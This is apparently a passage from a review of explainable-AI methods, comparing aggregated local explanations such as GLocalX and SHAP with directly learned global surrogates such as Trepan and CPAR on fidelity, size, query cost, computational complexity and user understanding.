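Direct learning usually optimises the summary itself. Trepan's priorities and BETA's objective both use the fidelity of the tree or rule set that the reader will see. Aggregation starts from local explanations that were each optimised for their own neighbourhood, and it can use only those explanations to build the summary. GLocalX is closer to direct learning because it checks fidelity after each merger, but it still cannot introduce a condition that no local rule contained.

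The two approaches also use different inputs. Local methods query the model near people whom somebody chose to explain, while direct methods query it over a whole estimated distribution. Direct methods therefore depend on a good estimate of that distribution, which may require data that an outsider can't get. Setzu and colleagues count this among the stricter requirements of global methods. Querying over the whole distribution also gives small groups little weight. A tree that mispredicts the model's output for every member of a group making up 1% of applicants loses only one percentage point of fidelity, and Trepan may reach its size limit before it corrects those errors.

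Finally, a directly learned summary doesn't provide a separate explanation of each decision. A patient can follow their own path through a Trepan tree, but the path explains the tree's output. For 5.9% of the heart patients in the test data, that output differed from the network's, so the path would explain a prediction that the network never made. A merged rule can also give the wrong prediction for a patient, but an auditor who has kept the local explanations can check that patient's own. The difference is clearest in the two ways of calculating SAGE. Both produce the same bars, but only the slower calculation also produces a value for each person, which an analyst could plot to find out whose predictions a feature makes worse.

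## How the two routes compare on fidelity, size, cost and human understanding

Setzu and colleagues came closest to testing the two routes head to head. They compared GLocalX with three direct learners trained on the same records, with the black box's outputs as labels: a full decision tree, a decision tree pruned to four levels, and CPAR, an algorithm that greedily builds a set of if-then rules. The table gives each summary's fidelity on held-out records, with its reported size in brackets.

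| Black box | GLocalX | Pruned tree | CPAR | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.929 (100) | 0.917 (1,068) |
| Adult, random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.944 (107) | 0.959 (926) |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 (24) | 0.848 (95) | 0.875 (2,956) |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) | 0.821 (69) | 0.789 (1,014) |
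| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.908 (53) | 0.906 (452) |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.850 (30) | 0.858 (70) | 0.875 (824) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.850 (221) | 0.853 (976) |
| German credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.773 (18) | 0.830 (76) |

GLocalX gives much smaller summaries, but often with somewhat lower fidelity. Its average fidelity is 85.1%, compared with 85.6% for the pruned trees, 86.6% for CPAR and 87.6% for the full trees. It has higher fidelity than CPAR on four black boxes and lower on the other four, and it also splits four to four with the pruned trees. On the Adult neural network, the fidelity of its five merged rules is within two percentage points of that of CPAR's hundred rules. The largest loss is on the COMPAS neural network, where its three merged rules match the black box on about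 40 fewer of the 649 test defendants than CPAR's 69 rules do.

The reported sizes probably exaggerate GLocalX's advantage over the trees. A tree with four levels of yes-or-no splits has at most 16 leaves, and so at most 16 rules, but the table gives sizes of 24 to 30 for the pruned trees. Such a tree has at most 30 nodes below its root, and always an even number of them. All 16 tree sizes in the table are even, which suggests that they are counts of these nodes. If so, the pruned trees have 13 to 16 rules each, and the tax fraud result, which looks like a comparison at nearly equal size, compares 26 merged rules with 15 from a tree.

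The number of rules also doesn't show how long they are. For the Adult support vector machine, GLocalX's ten rules have 77 conditions in total, while the pruned tree has at most 60, whichever way we measure its size.

Setzu and colleagues report finding significant differences in fidelity with a Friedman test, which compares methods by their average rank. This means only that the methods don't all perform alike. The baseline that pools every local rule performs poorly, and it alone could have produced the significant result if they included it in the test.

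The direct learners also had less information than GLocalX. They received one black-box output per record, while GLocalX used rules from LORE, which queries the model on many variants of each record before it produces a rule. Trepan would have generated its own extra inputs, but Setzu and colleagues discuss it only as related work.

### Can the rules replace the black box?

Setzu and colleagues suggest that GLocalX's rules are accurate enough to use in place of the black box. Their table of accuracy on the true labels gives these averages:

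| Dataset | Black boxes | GLocalX | Pruned tree | CPAR | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.945 |
| COMPAS | 0.673 | 0.726 | 0.868 | 0.790 | 0.593 |
| Tax fraud | 0.908 | 0.824 | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.854 |
| German credit | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.915 |

GLocalX is the least accurate of the four readable models on every dataset except COMPAS. The argument for replacement rests partly on the gap between fidelity and accuracy, which Setzu and colleagues treat as a sign of how well a summary will work as a classifier. They write that GLocalX has a smaller gap than CPAR and the full tree, but in their own averages, ignoring signs, its gap is the largest at 7.3 points, compared with 6.3 for the full tree, 3.7 for CPAR and 0.5 for the pruned tree.

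Some of the tree accuracies can't be right either. With two classes, a summary g can be correct where the black box f is wrong only if the two disagree, so

$$\text{accuracy}(g) \le \text{accuracy}(f) + \bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(g)\bigr)$$

The pruned COMPAS trees have an average fidelity of 83.9%. If the black boxes are 67.3% accurate, these trees can be at most 83.4% accurate, but the table gives 86.8%. The full Adult trees have an average fidelity of 91.7%, so they can be at most 88.4% accurate, but the table gives 94.5%. An earlier table in the same paper gives 81.3% for a full Adult tree. Setzu and colleagues trained that tree on true labels and a different part of the data, but this is unlikely to explain why trees that learned from an imperfect model are 13 points more accurate. The accuracy and fidelity tables may describe different trees, since the pruned COMPAS trees have an average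 size of 20 in one and 30 in the other.

Because of these errors, we can't tell how much worse GLocalX does than the trees, but nothing in the table supports using it to replace the black box. Someone who wants a replacement doesn't need to imitate the black box and can instead train a readable model on the true outcomes. GLocalX would have to outperform that model. On German credit, the paper's earlier table gives a tree trained this way an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 75.3% for the random forest. If those figures are correct, the lender has no reason to use the forest.

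### Missing comparisons

A fair test would set the same limit on rules or conditions for each method and plot fidelity as that limit rises. Setzu and colleagues varied the size of GLocalX's summaries but not the size of its competitors' summaries, so we don't know how well CPAR would perform with only five rules. BETA and MUSE would be even better comparisons because they optimise small rule sets directly.

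Gao and colleagues compared GIME with cluster-then-explain, a simple form of direct learning, but not with a tree or a rule set of similar length. The Adult result in *ExplainReduce* suggests that even a single linear model can be hard to outperform.

SHAP plots are harder to include in such a comparison because they make no predictions. Researchers could compare them with an additive surrogate by showing each to a different group of people and asking both groups to predict the model's output. Wallsberger and colleagues compared SAGE with mean absolute SHAP values, but they did not test plots or readers.

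### Counting the queries

Suppose an auditor wants to summarise a model of the Adult data and has the same 6,837 records as Setzu and colleagues. They don't report how many queries LORE made for each rule, so this example assumes 1,000. Each route also needs the black box's output for every record, either to train the summary or to check it.

| Route | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or CPAR on the existing records | 6,837 | 6,837 |
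| Trepan with 15 splits | 6,837 + up to 15 × 1,000 | up to 21,837 |
| GLocalX on 1% of the local rules | 6,837 + 68 × 1,000 | 74,837 |
| GLocalX on all the local rules | 6,837 + 6,837 × 1,000 | 6,843,837 |

The Trepan figure excludes the extra queries Trepan makes to decide whether a node should become a leaf. If each query takes a hundredth of a second, the first route takes just over a minute, the second under four minutes, the third about 12 minutes and the last one 19 hours. The last row depends heavily on the number of perturbed inputs assumed per explanation. Published local methods have used from ten to 15,000, which would put that row between about 75,000 and 103 million queries.

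Merging also takes computation that involves no queries. With 6,837 starting theories, GLocalX must rank about 23 million pairs before the first merger. Sampling 1% of the rules reduces this to 2,278 pairs. Fidelity changed little in the sampling experiments, so an auditor has good reason to start with a small sample.

A lender that has to explain every decision to the applicant has the local explanations on hand. Merging them requires almost no further queries, because the lender already knows the model's output for each applicant. An auditor who needs only the summary has to generate the local explanations first, and could instead use the same 6.8 million queries to build a much larger training set for a tree. Nobody in the work discussed here has tested which use of the queries gives higher fidelity.

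### Is a global explanation harder to find?

A query count doesn't tell us how hard it is to find the best explanation. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study that problem with complexity theory, for models whose inputs and outputs take two values. They call a set of features S a local sufficient reason for input x if those features settle the output whatever values the others take. A global sufficient reason does this for every input:

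$$\text{local: } f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \text{ for all } z, \qquad \text{global: } f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \text{ for all } x \text{ and } z$$

Here (x<sub>S</sub>; z<sub>S̄</sub>) is an input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. In the loan example, both facts together are a sufficient reason and neither is one alone. The difficulty of finding the smallest reason depends on the model:

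| Model | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No known algorithm solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. The global problem is therefore easier than the local one for trees and neural networks, but harder for linear models.

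The smallest global reason can be easier to find than the smallest reason for a single decision, because we can test each feature separately. Suppose that changing two features together reverses a decision. If we change them one at a time, one of the two steps must reverse it. A feature therefore either reverses some decision by itself or never matters, and the smallest global reason is the list of features that can reverse a decision by themselves. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, so finding the smallest may mean searching through sets of features.

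The local problem is easy for a linear model, because we can rank the features by how much each contributes to the applicant's score. For the global problem, we must find out whether a feature with a tiny weight ever changes the decision. That depends on whether some combination of the other weights comes close enough to the threshold, and there are exponentially many combinations.

Bassan and colleagues also prove that every global sufficient reason must share a feature with every local contrastive reason, which is a set of features whose change can reverse one decision. In the loan example, changing either fact reverses every decision, so the global reason must include both. This is a rare case of local explanations combining into a provably correct global one. It requires contrastive reasons for all possible inputs, but an auditor usually has them only for a sample.

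#### Allowing exceptions

A global reason of this strict kind excludes only features that never affect any output, so for a real model it may include nearly everything. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the requirement. They draw two inputs that agree on S and ask for the same output with probability at least δ:

$$v(S) = E_{x}\bigl[\Pr\nolimits_{z}\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr)\bigr] \ge \delta$$

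The local version leaves out the average over x, and it can fall when we add a feature. Suppose a lender refuses only self-employed people who want long loans, and approves everybody else. A salaried applicant who wants a long loan gets the same decision as 75% of all applicants, but the same decision as only 50% of those who want long loans. The global average can't fall when we add a feature, and here it rises from 0.625 with no features to 0.75 with loan length.

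A simple search therefore works for the global version. We start with all the features and repeatedly remove the one whose removal lowers v(S) least, as long as v(S) stays at or above δ. When we can't remove another feature without falling below δ, no smaller subset of the remaining features reaches δ either. On a fixed dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, whereas the corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

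The search needs only one black-box output per record, but it can give a useless answer. If the dataset includes each applicant's unique reference number, every record is compared only with itself, and the reference number alone gets a perfect score. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) argues more generally that a dataset covers a negligible share of the possible inputs when there are many features. It instead assumes that the features are independent and queries the model across the whole input space.

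For a limit of k features, Koriche and Bounia's method finds a set whose error, 1 - v(S), is within ε of the lowest possible. It also avoids the problem that greedy tree learners have with the loan model. Suppose the lender approves everybody with a guarantor and uses A × B for the rest. Selecting the guarantor feature reduces the error from 3/8 to 1/4. Adding either loan length or employment alone then changes nothing, but adding both reduces the error to zero. A greedy search that stops when no single feature helps would return only the guarantor. In tests on functions of this form with at least three relevant features, greedy search got stuck at an error of 1/4 in 28 of 30 runs, while their method found the right set every time.

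The method needs a huge number of queries:

$$Q = (2d + 1)\,b\,n, \qquad n \propto \frac{c^{2k}}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where d is the number of features, c is the largest number of values that a feature can take, and b grows slowly with the problem. With 16 two-valued features and k = 3, the settings in their experiments give about 1.6 billion queries, although only 65,536 different inputs exist. It would be far cheaper to query each input once. With about 60 features, listing every input is impossible, but the method then took several hours and its guarantee became trivial.

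Greedy search was also nearly as good on real data. Across nine datasets, it found the best set in 211 of 270 runs, compared with 246 for the new method. Greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the best. It took a fraction of a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the five datasets that Koriche and Bounia report in detail.

#### What the theory leaves out

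These theorems concern sets of features, which are much less informative than rules. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, Koriche and Bounia's three-feature summary consists of two tests of age and one of whether the defendant has more than two prior offences. An auditor can learn from it which facts to examine, but not which test results lead the network to predict reoffending.

Theory about SHAP values gives less support to the idea that global explanations are easier. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that global values are often as tractable as local ones for decision trees, linear models and tree ensembles that predict numbers. But their global value is a signed average, which can cancel to zero for every feature when features are forced to be independent, so computing it quickly is little help. Their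 results for neural networks are mostly negative, even with simplified definitions of a missing feature.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) covers both local and global explanations and reports that most of the explanation problems it considers are NP-hard in general. Efficient algorithms may still exist when the explanations are short or the models are limited in some way. Asking for a global explanation can make the problem easier or harder, depending on the model and on what counts as an explanation, so complexity theory doesn't favour either route overall.

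### What people learn from local explanations

People may aggregate explanations in their heads, reading several and forming an impression of the whole model. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how non-technical users do this. They showed SHAP explanations in a spreadsheet-like interface to 40 people in moderated sessions and to 107 crowd workers. The participants' sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

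The loan example shows how such an illusion could arise. Someone who reads explanations of three approved applicants, all salaried and wanting long loans, sees a positive value for loan length each time and may conclude that long loans help. Even four explanations chosen at random include all four kinds of applicant only 9% of the time. A global summary would include the other cases, unless it is an average that hides them.

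We can't tell from a fall in confidence how wrong people's impressions were, or whether a global summary would have done better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found mixed results in studies that added global explanations to local ones. In some studies, users understood the model better or were less likely to trust it too much, while in others the added explanations increased users' workload without improving their performance.

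The survey links the difference to the task. Global explanations tended to help when people worked from tables of data, for example to judge the risk of reoffending, because the connection between the data and the prediction was unclear. They helped less with text, where users could read the source and check the prediction. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways, so it remains a hypothesis to test experimentally.

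The reader's purpose matters too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports what experts thought of explanations intended to meet the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some considered global SHAP completely unhelpful for understanding a decision, while most found local SHAP helpful to some degree. Because the experts were judging explanations of a decision, a preference for local ones is unsurprising and doesn't show what they would want for an audit of the whole model. Their judgments are also opinions, which Chromik and colleagues' results suggest treating with caution.

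User studies of the summaries also don't show which route helps people understand a model better, because their scores aren't comparable. Participants in the GIME study predicted a model's outputs, whereas BETA's participants answered questions about what the summary implied. A better experiment would use one black box and give three groups different summaries that take the same time to read: selected local explanations, merged rules and a directly learned tree. A control group would get no summary. Participants would predict the model's output for new inputs and state their confidence, which would measure both how well they understand the model and whether they overestimate their understanding.

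### Choosing a route

The choice between the two routes often depends on what the auditor can access. An auditor who has a fixed list of past decisions and can't query the model can still train a tree on the list, but can't run LIME or LORE. One who has local rules and can query the model, but has no original records, can try GLocalX's data-free variant. If queries are slow or expensive, direct learning usually makes better use of a limited number of them.

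For tree ensembles, TreeExplainer computes exact SHAP values quickly, so starting with local explanations takes little time and preserves details that a bar chart loses. Other models usually require sampling, and computing time rises with each person explained. If the auditor suspects that features matter mainly in combination, a greedy tree is risky. A method that evaluates whole sets of rules, such as BETA, is safer, and so is a collection of local rules that each name all the features involved.

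An auditor who has to predict a model's decisions should start with a small, directly learned rule set or tree and check it on new inputs. A lender that must already give every applicant an explanation has more reason to aggregate those explanations, because it can trace each merged rule back to the applicants whose explanations produced it. An investigation of a complaint from a small group should also start with local explanations, because a global summary can be wrong about the whole group and still have high overall fidelity.
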